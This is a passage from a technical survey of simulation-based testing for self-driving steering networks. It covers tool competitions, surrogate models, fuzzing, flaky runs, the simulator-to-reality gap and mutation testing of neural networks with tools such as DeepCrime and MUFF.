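That best grid used the two driving measures as its axes and is the least useful for finding causes, since a cell for "drives far from the lane centre" will naturally contain lane departures. A grid of turn sharpness against number of turns suggests a fix to an engineer, such as more training data with tight bends. Zohdinasab and colleagues call a cell failure-prone only if more than 80% of the roads generated for it failed and the lower end of the confidence interval is above 65%. With a 95% interval, a cell needs at least eight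 roads to qualify, and if it has only eight, all of them must have failed. Choosing the features also takes expert judgement, which *TopoMap* (2025) tries to replace with a neural network that learns to tell groups of inputs apart.

### The tool competition

Since 2021 a workshop on search-based testing, first called SBST and now SBFT, has run a competition for tools that test self-driving cars. Five tools entered the first self-driving track (Panichella, 2021). *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) reports that by the following year the organisers were using two drivers, DAVE-2 and the simulator's built-in agent, BeamNG.AI. BeamNG.AI needs no camera because it has access to the shape of the whole road in advance.

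*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) gives the rules for the 2024 edition, the latest that required tools to generate new roads. Each tool had three hours per run on a 200 by 200 m map. Roads could not cross themselves, turn too sharply or leave the map. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h and failed when 85% of the car was outside the lane, while DAVE-2 drove at up to 25 km/h and failed when 10% of the car was outside.

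The organisers ranked tools by the variety of their failures. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) explained the same approach a year earlier in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, saying that similar failures probably expose the same problem repeatedly. They placed each failure on a four-feature version of the DeepHyperion map, using only the 30 m of road on either side of the point where the vehicle left the road. The 2024 score combined the share of the map covered with a second measure based on clusters of similar failures.

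| Tool | BeamNG.AI failures | BeamNG.AI variety | DAVE-2 failures | DAVE-2 variety | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

OptAngle came last in the competition, even though it made BeamNG.AI fail on almost half of the valid roads it generated. CRAG won on DAVE-2, where failures were much rarer. CRAG first works through combinations of high-level road properties, then searches for concrete roads within each combination, which is close to the combination counting that NIST recommends. Scores can be compared only within one edition of the competition, because the map's size depends on what all the entrants found. Results for the two drivers can't be compared either, because their speeds and failure limits differed.

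By then, under 4% of each tool's roads were invalid, compared with nearly half of WOGAN's in 2023. But the competition's rules are geometric, so a valid road may still be one that no highway engineer would build.

The task has since changed. In 2025 entrants had to select tests from an existing collection, and Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*, received a single tool. In 2026 they had to put existing tests in order, so that the failing ones run early. The standard score for this is

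APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing tests' positions)/(n × m) + 1/(2n),

for n tests of which m fail. With ten tests and one failure, running the failing test first scores 0.95 and running it last scores 0.05. The only entrant at the April 2026 workshop, ITEP4SDC, averaged 0.79 against 0.50 for a random order, but Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, could compute this only for the 14% of test suites that the tool managed to order at all.

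A companion event drew four entrants. Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026) report in *ICST Tool Competition 2026* that RoadFury did best, scoring 0.80 and always producing a test ordering. Its orderings reached the last failing test after an average of 55 minutes of simulated driving, compared with 96 minutes for a random order.

### Predicting the result before the drive

A tool like RoadFury has to estimate from a road's shape whether the car will fail on it. A model that stands in for the simulator in this way, using less computation, is called a surrogate. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes SDC-Scissor, which labels each road safe or unsafe from its geometry so that testers can skip the easy ones. Test generators can also use surrogates. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) reports that a surrogate that predicts how close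 a drone will come to an obstacle raised the share of critical tests from about 10% to 42%. At those rates, finding ten critical cases takes about 24 simulations instead of 100.

The saving depends on the surrogate accurately predicting the results of the tests it rejects. Those tests are not simulated, so a type of failure missing from the surrogate's training runs can stay hidden. Its predictions also apply to the controller that produced those runs, and may become obsolete if the steering network is retrained. Simulating a random sample of the rejected roads would reveal both problems with modest extra computation.

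### Traffic, weather and near misses

Lane-keeping tests on an empty road leave out most of what a car encounters. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveFuzz, which tests complete driving systems in CARLA, a simulator with city streets and traffic. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. DriveFuzz alters the car's start and destination, the other vehicles and pedestrians, the weather, and invisible slippery patches on the road. The test oracle is based on traffic rules, and a run fails if the car collides, commits an offence or gets stuck. If the run passes, DriveFuzz scores how recklessly the car drove, for example how hard it accelerated, and uses that score to choose which scenarios to alter further.

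Kim and colleagues found 33 new bugs. Seventeen were in Autoware, a full open-source driving system, 13 were in CARLA's own driving agent, and three were in the simulator itself. They reported 34 bugs, including one that was already known, and the developers had confirmed ten of them when the paper appeared.

DriveFuzz alters a scenario from its beginning and reruns all of it. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, save time by returning to the moments when a successful run nearly went wrong. Their tool, Foresee, works in four steps:

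1. Take a run without a collision and find every vehicle that came within 10 m of the car, and every pedestrian within 50 m.
2. Check whether their paths crossed the car's. If they didn't, change the car's speed and turning rate slightly and check whether any of the altered paths passes within 2 m. Rank the moments by risk.
3. Cut out a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the riskiest moments.
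4. Make four variants of each clip, by swapping the nearest road user for a different model or giving a nearby vehicle a random steering input, and simulate them.

They tested two systems that drive from camera and laser-scanner data, InterFuser and Transfuser, on about a hundred collision-free routes each. For comparison they chose clips at random, or with SelfOracle, which flags unfamiliar camera images. On InterFuser they also tried every second of every route. These are the average numbers of collisions with 10-second clips and up to four risky moments per route:

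| How the clips were chosen | InterFuser | Transfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |
| Every second | 233 | not run |

Foresee found 40% as many collisions as the exhaustive search, in 6.4 hours instead of 66.5. Across both driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, it found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. Most of that advantage came from InterFuser, and on Transfuser the improvement over random choice was very small. The paper's 34% failure rate for InterFuser is per risky moment. Each moment produces four simulations, and about 8% of the simulations ended in a collision.

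Foresee also found failures that DriveFuzz had missed. Over two rounds on InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 33 failures, and Foresee found another 31 on the routes where DriveFuzz had found none. On Transfuser, DriveFuzz found 37 and Foresee found another 17.

Some of these collisions may not be the controller's fault. The random steering input can take any value the simulator accepts, up to full lock, although Naziri and Stocco describe their changes as small. A car that swerves into the next lane at close range may be impossible to avoid, and most of the collisions were side impacts. The results for Apollo, an industrial driving system, are more informative. Apollo had driven the original route without failing, but when another car edged into its lane, it planned a sharp avoiding path, its steering began to oscillate, and the car drifted off the lane into walls and poles.

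### Runs that don't repeat

The same test in CARLA can end differently from one run to the next, so Naziri and Stocco ran everything three times and averaged the results. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA even with identical starting conditions and events. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky, meaning that they could pass or fail with nothing changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and the timing of parallel processes among the causes. In a closed loop, even a tiny difference in one image affects the rest of the drive.

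Lane-keeping tests on empty roads appear to be more stable. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests in its SDC-Scissor experiments were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and excludes them from the dataset. This makes the dataset cleaner, but it probably removes the kind of road that DeepJanus searches for, one near the failure boundary, where a small disturbance can change the test result.

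A search makes the problem worse because it keeps the lowest-scoring run, which may have scored low only by chance. Testers can repeat the lowest-scoring candidates to check them, but this takes many runs. If a car leaves a certain road in 20% of runs, a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Repetition also can't correct consistent simulator errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows that the same lane-keeping network can pass a road in one simulator and fail it in another.

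### When to stop

DeepJanus stopped after 100 generations, DeepHyperion after ten hours and the competition tools after three hours. These are budget limits and don't show how many kinds of failure remain. Random testing can at least bound the failure rate. If a car completes 1,000 roads drawn at random from its operational design domain without failing, its failure rate on such roads is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A search gives no such estimate, whether or not it finds failures, because it picks roads for their difficulty rather than how often they occur.

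Coverage targets are the usual substitute, but there is no agreement on what to cover. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found that the most common target was a list of requirements. Eight publications used scenarios, and six used situations, meaning combinations of conditions inside or outside the vehicle. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) divided three measurements of the surroundings into six levels each, giving 216 combinations. It acknowledged that using any such grid means assuming that every situation in a cell triggers the same fault. DeepHyperion's results contradict that assumption for its own grids, where a cell's failure probability can be anywhere between zero and one.

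A statistical alternative is to calculate how many scenarios a tester must draw at random to see every kind, as if collecting a set of cards. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses this method to calculate how much data is needed to include, with a chosen confidence, every category above a certain frequency. For a single category that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, about 3,000 random draws give a 95% chance of including it, and for one in 10,000, about 30,000 draws are needed. The tester has to decide which frequency is rare enough to ignore, and a dataset that contains a category may still lack the particular case in which the car fails. Another possible rule for when to stop testing is to plant faults in the messages between the system's components and add tests until they detect enough of the faults.

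## Carrying simulated results over to physical vehicles and robots

Failures that a search finds in a simulator matter only if a physical vehicle would fail the same way. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, and describes two ways these differences can mislead testers. A simulator that is harsher than reality produces false failures, so engineers waste time on faults the vehicle doesn't have. It can also be gentler than reality and hide real failures, which is more dangerous because nobody knows to look for them.

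### Four sources of mismatch

Simulated images usually show cleaner road surfaces, simpler lighting and emptier surroundings than real ones. A network trained on real images may drive badly in a simulator because the images are unfamiliar, which is a false failure. But simulation can also miss real failures if its plain backgrounds leave out clutter that would confuse the network on a real road.

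Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave a small physical car and its simulated copy the same steering commands. The simulated car's average turning radius was 0.98 m in both directions, while the physical car's was 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left, so the simulator could hide a failure on a tight left-hand bend. Simulated steering that is too weak can instead produce failures that a physical car would not have. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* suggests weak steering as a reason why many failures occurred only in the Udacity simulator.

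A simulator can hide the effects of delay by pausing until the network has finished, whereas a real car keeps moving while its camera, computer and steering motor work. In the bicycle-model example, the feedback rule keeps the car stable at 25 m/s only if the total delay is below about 0.46 seconds. With a longer delay, the corrections come so late that the car weaves more and more widely, while a simulation without delay would show it settling smoothly. A slow simulation computer can also cause false failures by adding delay that the real car doesn't have.

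Sensor noise, the random variation in real images, can cause steering errors that never appear with clean simulated images. It can also disrupt a pattern designed to mislead the network, so such an attack may be less dangerous on a real vehicle or robot than in a simulator without noise.

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends measuring how driving worsens as testers add delay and noise. It also warns that the controller that ranks first in simulation may not rank first on the real car, which matters to anyone using a simulator to choose between two networks.

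### Mind the Gap

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared simulated and physical tests of the same three network designs: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They used the radio-controlled Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model that runs open-source driving software. It appeals to researchers mainly because it comes with a simulator, unlike the similar DeepPiCar and JetRacer. The car and track together cost about $500.

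The 11-metre physical track was 52 cm wide, and the car drove at up to 5 km/h. The researchers built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the camera's position, field of view and frame rate. They trained each design twice, once on 30 laps driven by hand in the simulator and once on 30 driven on the real track. Each comparison is between two networks with different weights, so some of the differences may come from training rather than from the environment.

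The physical car could not measure its lateral error, so the researchers estimated it from the camera images. They started with simulated images, for which the lateral error is known exactly, and made them look real with a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to convert images between two styles using collections that need not match one to one. They trained another network to estimate lateral error from the converted images. On real images taken with the car standing at known positions, its estimates were off by 2.3 cm on average.

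All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers also measured each network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly on the same image with random neurons switched off and calculating how much the steering angle varied.

| Measurement | Simulated and physical driving compared |
|---|---|
| Steering angle | No significant difference for any network |
| Lateral error | Significant differences: large for Chauffeur, small for DAVE-2, negligible for Epoch |
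| Uncertainty | Significantly higher on the physical car: large difference for Epoch, small for Chauffeur, negligible for DAVE-2 |

The agreement on steering angles is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, since any car that completes the lap has to take the same bends. Lateral error is more informative, but the values from the physical car include estimation error, which could explain part of the difference from simulation.

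The researchers then altered the images over 642 one-lap runs. In 570 runs, they applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths. In the other 72, they added an adversarial pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. They made all of these changes in software, so the physical car did not drive in real fog.

| Disturbance | Environment | Completed the lap | Left the track but recovered | Left the track for good |
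|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Simulated | 88 | 45 | 152 |
| Corruption | Physical | 79 | 15 | 191 |
| Adversarial pattern | Simulated | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Adversarial pattern | Physical | 14 | 0 | 22 |

Corrupted images caused failures about equally often in simulation and on the physical car, but the physical car recovered much less often. Adversarial patterns did less harm on the physical car than in simulation, and no attack had a worse result there. The researchers conclude that simulation is enough for adversarial tests, but they tried only one kind of attack, in 36 pairs of runs.

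Simulated and physical results matched less closely on individual tests than these totals suggest. Only 58% of the corruption tests had the same severity score in both environments. The score combines the type of failure with the section of track where it happened. Of 86 tests that the car completed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical track, and in 21 of those the car left the track and did not return.

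Uncertainty in simulation helped somewhat to identify unreliable passes. If testers used the physical car to repeat only the passes with above-median uncertainty, they would skip 44 of the 86 tests and miss four of the 21 severe failures, or 19%. The paper reports this share as 5% because it divides by all 86 tests. It also estimates that skipping the tests would save 13 hours, but at the stated five minutes per test, 44 tests take less than four hours.

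### Finding the cause of a disagreement

In their 2025 experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the same trained network in full simulation, in fully real driving and in two hybrids, replacing the simulated parts one at a time. In the first hybrid, vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives but the network receives simulated images rendered from the car's current position. In the second, mixed reality, the network receives real camera images with simulated obstacles added. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car to within a millimetre.

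They tested a version of DAVE-2 trained on real images, and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. These are the numbers of failed runs in the tests where the environments disagreed:

| Test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated images | Real car, mixed images | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
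| DAVE-2, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The first row shows false failures. They persisted when a real car did the driving and disappeared when the images were mostly real, so the simulated images were the cause. In the second row, a failure did not show up in the same simulator. A tester can't correct for both problems with a fixed safety margin. The second result is less certain, because a car that fails half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three runs in a row.

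The modular system's failures came from its obstacle detection. When the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real car.

Mixed reality reproduced the real results best, partly because most of each image is real. It also needs a physical car, a track and a tracking system, so it is better suited to repeating selected tests than to searching thousands of roads. We can learn little about delay from the experiments, because every controller ran on the same workstation and issued commands at the same rate.

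### Digital siblings

Many testers have no simulator that accurately models their own vehicle. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, proposed using two general-purpose simulators instead, which they call digital siblings. They used BeamNG and Udacity to predict failures in the Donkey Car's simulator:

1. Train one steering network on equal numbers of images from all three simulators.
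2. Search for difficult roads with DeepHyperion, separately in BeamNG and Udacity. Sort the roads into a grid by number of turns and sharpest curvature.
3. Run each simulator's roads in the other one, so that both grids contain the same roads.
4. Calculate the share of failed runs in each cell of each grid, and multiply the two shares.
5. Run all the roads in the Donkey Car simulator and compare the results with the prediction.

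If the car fails on 80% of a cell's roads in BeamNG and 50% in Udacity, the combined score is 0.4. If it never fails in one of them, the score is zero. The score ranks cells but is a poor estimate of the failure rate, since a 50% failure rate in both simulators gives a score of only 0.25.

Biagiola and colleagues repeated the procedure with images that a CycleGAN had made to look real. The table shows how well each prediction correlated with the failure rate in the Donkey Car simulator, where 1 would be a perfect match:

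| Network and images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, plain | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2, translated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, translated | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, translated | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The average correlation is 0.55 for the combination, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. Combining the simulators hardly improves on BeamNG alone, but it is useful when a tester doesn't know which simulator is better. However, the multiplication removes failures that occur in only one simulator, and some of those may be real.

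Biagiola and colleagues used a physical car only to collect real images for training the CycleGANs, and ran all their driving tests in simulation. They justify using the Donkey Car simulator in place of the physical car by citing the matching steering angles in *Mind the Gap!*, but that paper also found that 29% of the tests that passed in the simulator failed on the real track.

A later tool, MultiSim, tests each road in two simulators during the search and favours roads where the car does badly in both. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* counts a failure as valid if it recurs in all five repeat runs in every simulator not used in the search. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. Single-simulator searches scored lower partly because their failures had to recur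 in two other simulators, while MultiSim's had to recur in only one.

The choice of simulators also matters. With BeamNG and the Donkey Car simulator, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 but only 26% for TCP, a network that also receives a planned path. If three simulators all leave out the same effect, such as steering delay, they can all produce the same wrong result for a physical car.

### Translating simulated images

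A CycleGAN can also translate the network's input images into realistic-looking ones while the simulated car is driving. In the digital-siblings study, networks trained and tested on translated images completed 95% of 25 test roads in the Donkey Car simulator, compared with 69% for networks that used untranslated images. Translation may have helped by making the three simulators' images look more alike. But with translated images, it was harder to use one simulator to predict failures in another (see the lower half of the table).

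Image translation can correct colours, textures and lighting, but not how the car turns or how long its steering takes to respond, and it makes each control cycle longer. It can also add objects or move a lane line, a weakness it shares with DeepRoad's generated weather. Biagiola and colleagues chose their translation networks by looking at the results, and treated the cars' good driving as indirect evidence that translation had preserved the important details. A slightly shifted lane line could pass both checks and still change the lateral error.

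### From a scale car to a road car

Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies in 2026 and found only one that examines whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one. They note that physically driving a scale car doesn't in itself show that the results carry over.

A scale car can't match a road car in every respect at once. Relative to its size, a 1:16 car at 1.4 m/s moves as fast as a full-size car at 22 m/s (81 km/h). But sideways acceleration is v²/r, so on a bend with 16 times the radius, a full-size car reaches the same sideways acceleration at only 5.6 m/s (20 km/h). The scale car therefore tests whether the network reacts quickly enough for fast driving, but demands only as much tyre grip as slow driving. Its suspension and weight distribution also differ from a road car's.

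The findings about images are the most likely to carry over. DAVE-2's failure in an unfamiliar room resembles the trouble that NVIDIA's full-size car had with new fencing and banners in Las Vegas. The measured rates are less likely to carry over. On the real track, 29% of simulated passes failed, but that figure comes from one small car, one track and one simulator, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for a road car.

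To estimate how often the simulator's passes are wrong, testers have to repeat some of the simulated tests on the road car, as Fremont and colleagues did in one of the surveyed studies. If 30 randomly chosen tests that passed in simulation all pass on the road car too, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the simulator's passes are wrong for that car under those conditions.

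## Making and killing mutants of a steering network

Passing a set of tests is reassuring only if a faulty controller would have failed them. Mutation testing checks this by making copies of the system, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and counting how many the tests fail to detect. This count measures the quality of the tests, not the safety of the controller, so even a dangerous controller can have excellent tests.

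Researchers also use the word "mutation" when tools such as DeepWalk and DeepJanus alter images or roads to create new tests, without changing the controller.

### Mutation testing of ordinary code

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, describe the usual procedure for conventional software:

1. Run the tests on the original program and set aside any that fail.
2. Apply mutation operators, which are rules such as "replace a plus sign with a minus sign", to make many copies with one small change each.
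3. Run the remaining tests on every copy. The tests kill a mutant if any result differs from the original's. Otherwise the mutant survives.
4. Divide the number of killed mutants by the total to get the mutation score.

Suppose a mutant of the hand-written steering rule from the bicycle-model example, δ = −0.5y − 0.3θ, with y in metres and the angles in degrees, has a plus sign before the second term. If the only test puts the car 0.4 m off centre and parallel to the lane, both versions output −0.2 degrees and the mutant survives. The tester can see from the changed line that no test includes a heading error, and adds one with the car in the centre but pointing 2 degrees off. The original outputs −0.6 degrees and the mutant +0.6, so the new test kills the mutant.

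Some mutants can't be killed because they always give the same output as the original program. For example, if the original caps the steering command at 25 degrees when it is above 25, a mutant that caps it when it is 25 or above behaves identically. Testers should leave these equivalent mutants out of the total, because they lower the mutation score without revealing a gap in the tests.

This procedure does not work well on a steering network's code, because the code determines so little of how the network steers. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, applied a standard code-mutation tool to the 52-line program that trains a network on Udacity driving data, producing 70 mutants. They discarded 20 as meaningless, for example because the mutant never trained the network, and 14 more crashed. The tests killed 13 of the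 remaining 36. Researchers therefore plant faults in the training data, the training settings or the trained weights.

### Faults planted before training

A pre-training operator changes the training data or the training program before a new network is trained from scratch. Ma and colleagues proposed the first such operators, which duplicate, delete, mislabel, shuffle or add noise to training data, or change the network's layers. They did not try to imitate developers' mistakes.

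Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, did try. They went through three collections of real faults in neural-network software, drawn from sources such as programmers' forums, bug reports and interviews. They left out faults that simply crash the program, since any test would notice those. From the rest they defined 35 operators and built 24 of them into a tool, also called DeepCrime. For a steering network, some of these operators work as follows:

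- **Change labels.** The operator expects categories, so DeepCrime first sorts the steering angles into three groups: more than one standard deviation to one side, more than one to the other, and everything between. It then gives some images from the largest group a label from another group, so that a picture of a straight road is stored with the steering for a bend.
- **Remove data.** DeepCrime deletes the same share of images from each group, as if the team had recorded too little driving.
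- **Unbalance data.** It deletes images only from the less common groups, which are normally the bends.
- **Make outputs overlap.** It copies images from the largest group and stores the copies with labels from the second largest, so that the same view has two conflicting answers.
- **Change the training settings.** It shortens training, makes each adjustment of the weights smaller, or replaces the loss function.

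Many operators have a strength setting, and most settings are of little use. In Jahangirova and Tonella's experiments with 4,411 Udacity training images, the full set of 1,103 test images could not detect random mislabelling in 10% of the chosen group, but could at 25%. At 50%, every test set killed the mutant, even a random sample of 55 images. A mutant that almost any test kills is called trivial, and it can't be used to tell good tests from bad ones.

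DeepCrime uses a binary search to find how strong a fault must be for the tests to detect it. If the fault is removing data, for example, it starts by removing 99%. If the tests kill that mutant, it tries about 50%, then 25% or 75% depending on the result, and continues until it has narrowed the boundary to a range of about five percentage points. The search assumes that a stronger fault is always easier to detect.

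Humbatova and colleagues could apply 15 of the operators to DAVE-2, but only seven produced any mutant that the training images could kill. The operator that removes training images of bends produced none, even at full strength. This is surprising because NVIDIA's group gave curves extra weight when training the original network. Removing training data at random became detectable once about 13% was gone.

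### Faults planted in a finished network

A post-training operator alters the weights or layers of a network that has already learned to steer. DeepMutation included such operators, and its successor, *DeepMutation++* (2019), has eight for networks like DAVE-2. They multiply weights by random noise, shuffle a neuron's incoming weights, block a neuron, reverse the sign of its output, swap two neurons, or remove, add or duplicate a layer. If a neuron responded to the right-hand lane line, blocking that neuron would make the network respond less to the line.

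These mutants take seconds to make because nothing has to be retrained. But developers don't reverse the sign of a neuron by accident, and the changes often damage the network badly. On the Udacity network, Jahangirova and Tonella found that shuffling the weights of 0.1% of neurons was enough to make a killable mutant, and shuffling 0.5% made a trivial one. *DeepMutation++* lets the user set a quality threshold to discard badly damaged mutants, but a strict threshold can leave only mutants that can't be killed, and sometimes leaves none.

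Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, designed two gentler operators. The weight inhibitor picks a share ρ of the network's weights at random and shrinks each one:

w′ = w × (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.2, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.40. The neuron inhibitor does the same to the outgoing weights of randomly chosen neurons. Neither operator can change a weight's sign, whereas DeepMutation++'s random noise can if it is large and negative. Kim and colleagues set ρ to 5% for the weight inhibitor and used a search to choose λ. In NVIDIA's original DAVE-2, 5% would be about 12,500 weights.

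The newest work no longer writes these rules by hand. *TensorMutation* (2026) trains a model to produce the changes to the weights.

### Deciding when a mutant is dead

DeepMutation's kill rule is meant for networks that sort images into classes, such as handwritten digits. A test image kills a class of a mutant if the original puts the image in that class and the mutant doesn't. The score is then

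score = (killed classes, summed over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

If the tests kill 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 of the ten digits in five mutants, the score is 25/50 = 0.5.

A steering network outputs an angle instead of a class, so a mutant's output may differ only slightly from the original's, for example 3.2 degrees instead of 3.1. If any difference counted as a kill, the first image would kill every mutant. Ma and colleagues suggest a tolerance chosen by the user. Jahangirova and Tonella tried this on the Udacity network, counting a mutant as killed if its steering was off by more than the tolerance on at least one image. With tolerances of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the tests killed every mutant in every run, so the rule did not distinguish weak tests from strong ones.

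A second problem is that training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data with the same program will steer slightly differently. A difference between one original and one mutant may therefore have nothing to do with the planted fault.

Jahangirova and Tonella's solution was to compare groups of networks. DeepCrime applies it like this:

1. Train the original 20 times and the mutant 20 times.
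2. Run the same test images through all 40 networks and record each network's average error.
3. Calculate the effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' mean errors divided by the typical spread within a group.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect.
5. Count the mutant as killed if d ≥ 0.5 and p < 0.05.

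DeepCrime's DAVE-2 networks had a mean squared error of 0.014. If the errors within each group have a standard deviation of 0.003, a mutant with a mean of 0.017 has d = 1.0 and p ≈ 0.003, so the tests kill it. A mutant with a mean of 0.015 has d = 0.33 and p ≈ 0.3, so it survives.

With 20 networks in each group, the effect-size condition is redundant, because a standard two-sample test gives p < 0.05 only if d is at least about 0.64. The condition begins to matter above about 30 networks per group, where smaller differences become significant.

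For steering, the rule's main weakness is that it measures a fault against the random variation between trainings, not against the width of a lane. A dangerous fault can survive if retrained copies of a network vary a lot, and the tests will kill a harmless one if the copies barely vary. Like any average error over images, the rule can also miss a steady pull to one side, so some researchers judge mutants by how they drive. It also compares two ways of training a network, although a car runs only one of the resulting networks.

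Averaging also means that adding tests can make a killed mutant count as surviving, which cannot happen in ordinary mutation testing. A thousand new images on which the mutant steers normally may dilute the difference until it is no longer significant. This may be why, in Jahangirova and Tonella's results for one image classifier, a random 5% of the test images had a mutation score of 65% and a random 50% scored only 57%. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) redefines the statistical rule so that adding tests cannot lower the score.

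A rule applied to each image separately avoids the dilution. *UAMTERS* (2026) uses one for robot vision software that detects objects. It counts a mutant as killed if, over repeated runs on at least one image, the mutant misses objects or reports objects that aren't there significantly often. Such a rule has to allow for the number of images, because at a 5% significance level about 120 of 2,432 images would appear to kill a mutant by chance.

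Testers can also estimate each image's killing probability as the share of retrained pairs in which the original steers acceptably and the mutant doesn't. If that happens in 14 of 20 pairs, the estimate is 0.7, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.84. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) uses these probabilities to choose better mutants.

For DAVE-2, Humbatova and colleagues accepted steering within 0.3 of the recorded value. They had no external standard and chose this threshold by looking at the original network's predictions. If the labels use the scale that Tian and colleagues assumed, 0.3 is 7.5 degrees. An error of that size at the front wheels would take the car in the bicycle-model example out of its lane in about 0.7 seconds at 30 km/h.

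### From kills to a score

DeepCrime calculates a separate score for each operator, based on how strong a fault has to be before the tests notice it:

score = (settings killed by both the test and the training images) / (settings killed by the training images)

DeepCrime uses the training images as the reference because the network should be most sensitive to them. If even these images can't kill a mutant, DeepCrime excludes it as probably equivalent.

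Kim and colleagues give an example with an operator that adds noise to a share of the training images. The training images kill every mutant in which at least 30% of images are noisy. The test images need at least 50%. The score is therefore

(1.0 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.3) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71

A test set that also detected the fault from 30% upwards would score 1. The test set's overall score is the average over all operators.

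A planted fault may affect steering only in conditions that the training data lacks, such as fog in a data set recorded in sunshine. The training images, which DeepCrime uses as its reference, can't kill that mutant. DeepCrime therefore counts it as probably equivalent, and foggy test images that kill it don't raise the test set's mutation score.

Redundant mutants can also distort the score. A mutant is redundant if every image that kills some harder mutant also kills it. Humbatova and colleagues found that 37 of the 40 killable mutants of DAVE-2 were redundant, mostly because of one very hard mutant made by mislabelling 18.75% of the largest group of images. Without it, only seven were redundant, six of them made by changing the loss function.

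Researchers also need to know whether an operator produces useful mutants. They measure this by comparing scores for a strong and a weak test set:

sensitivity = (score of strong set − score of weak set) / score of strong set

If the strong set scores 0.8 and the weak set 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.75. If both sets kill an operator's mutants equally often, the operator's sensitivity is zero, and a tester cannot use its scores to tell which set is better.

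### Using survivors to find new tests

The surviving mutant in the steering-rule example led directly to the missing test, but a surviving mutant of a network rarely does. As Jahangirova and Tonella note, a tester who knows that a mutant has a different activation function in one layer still doesn't know which images to add.

Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, automated this step with a search:

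1. Use DeepCrime to find a mutant that the training data can kill but the current tests can't.
2. Take one copy of the original network and five separately trained copies of the mutant.
3. Start from inputs that the original handles correctly, and alter them slightly.
4. Score each altered input by how close the five mutants come to failing on it, and by how much it differs from inputs already found.
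5. Save inputs on which the original is right and at least one mutant is wrong. Add them to the tests and run DeepCrime again.

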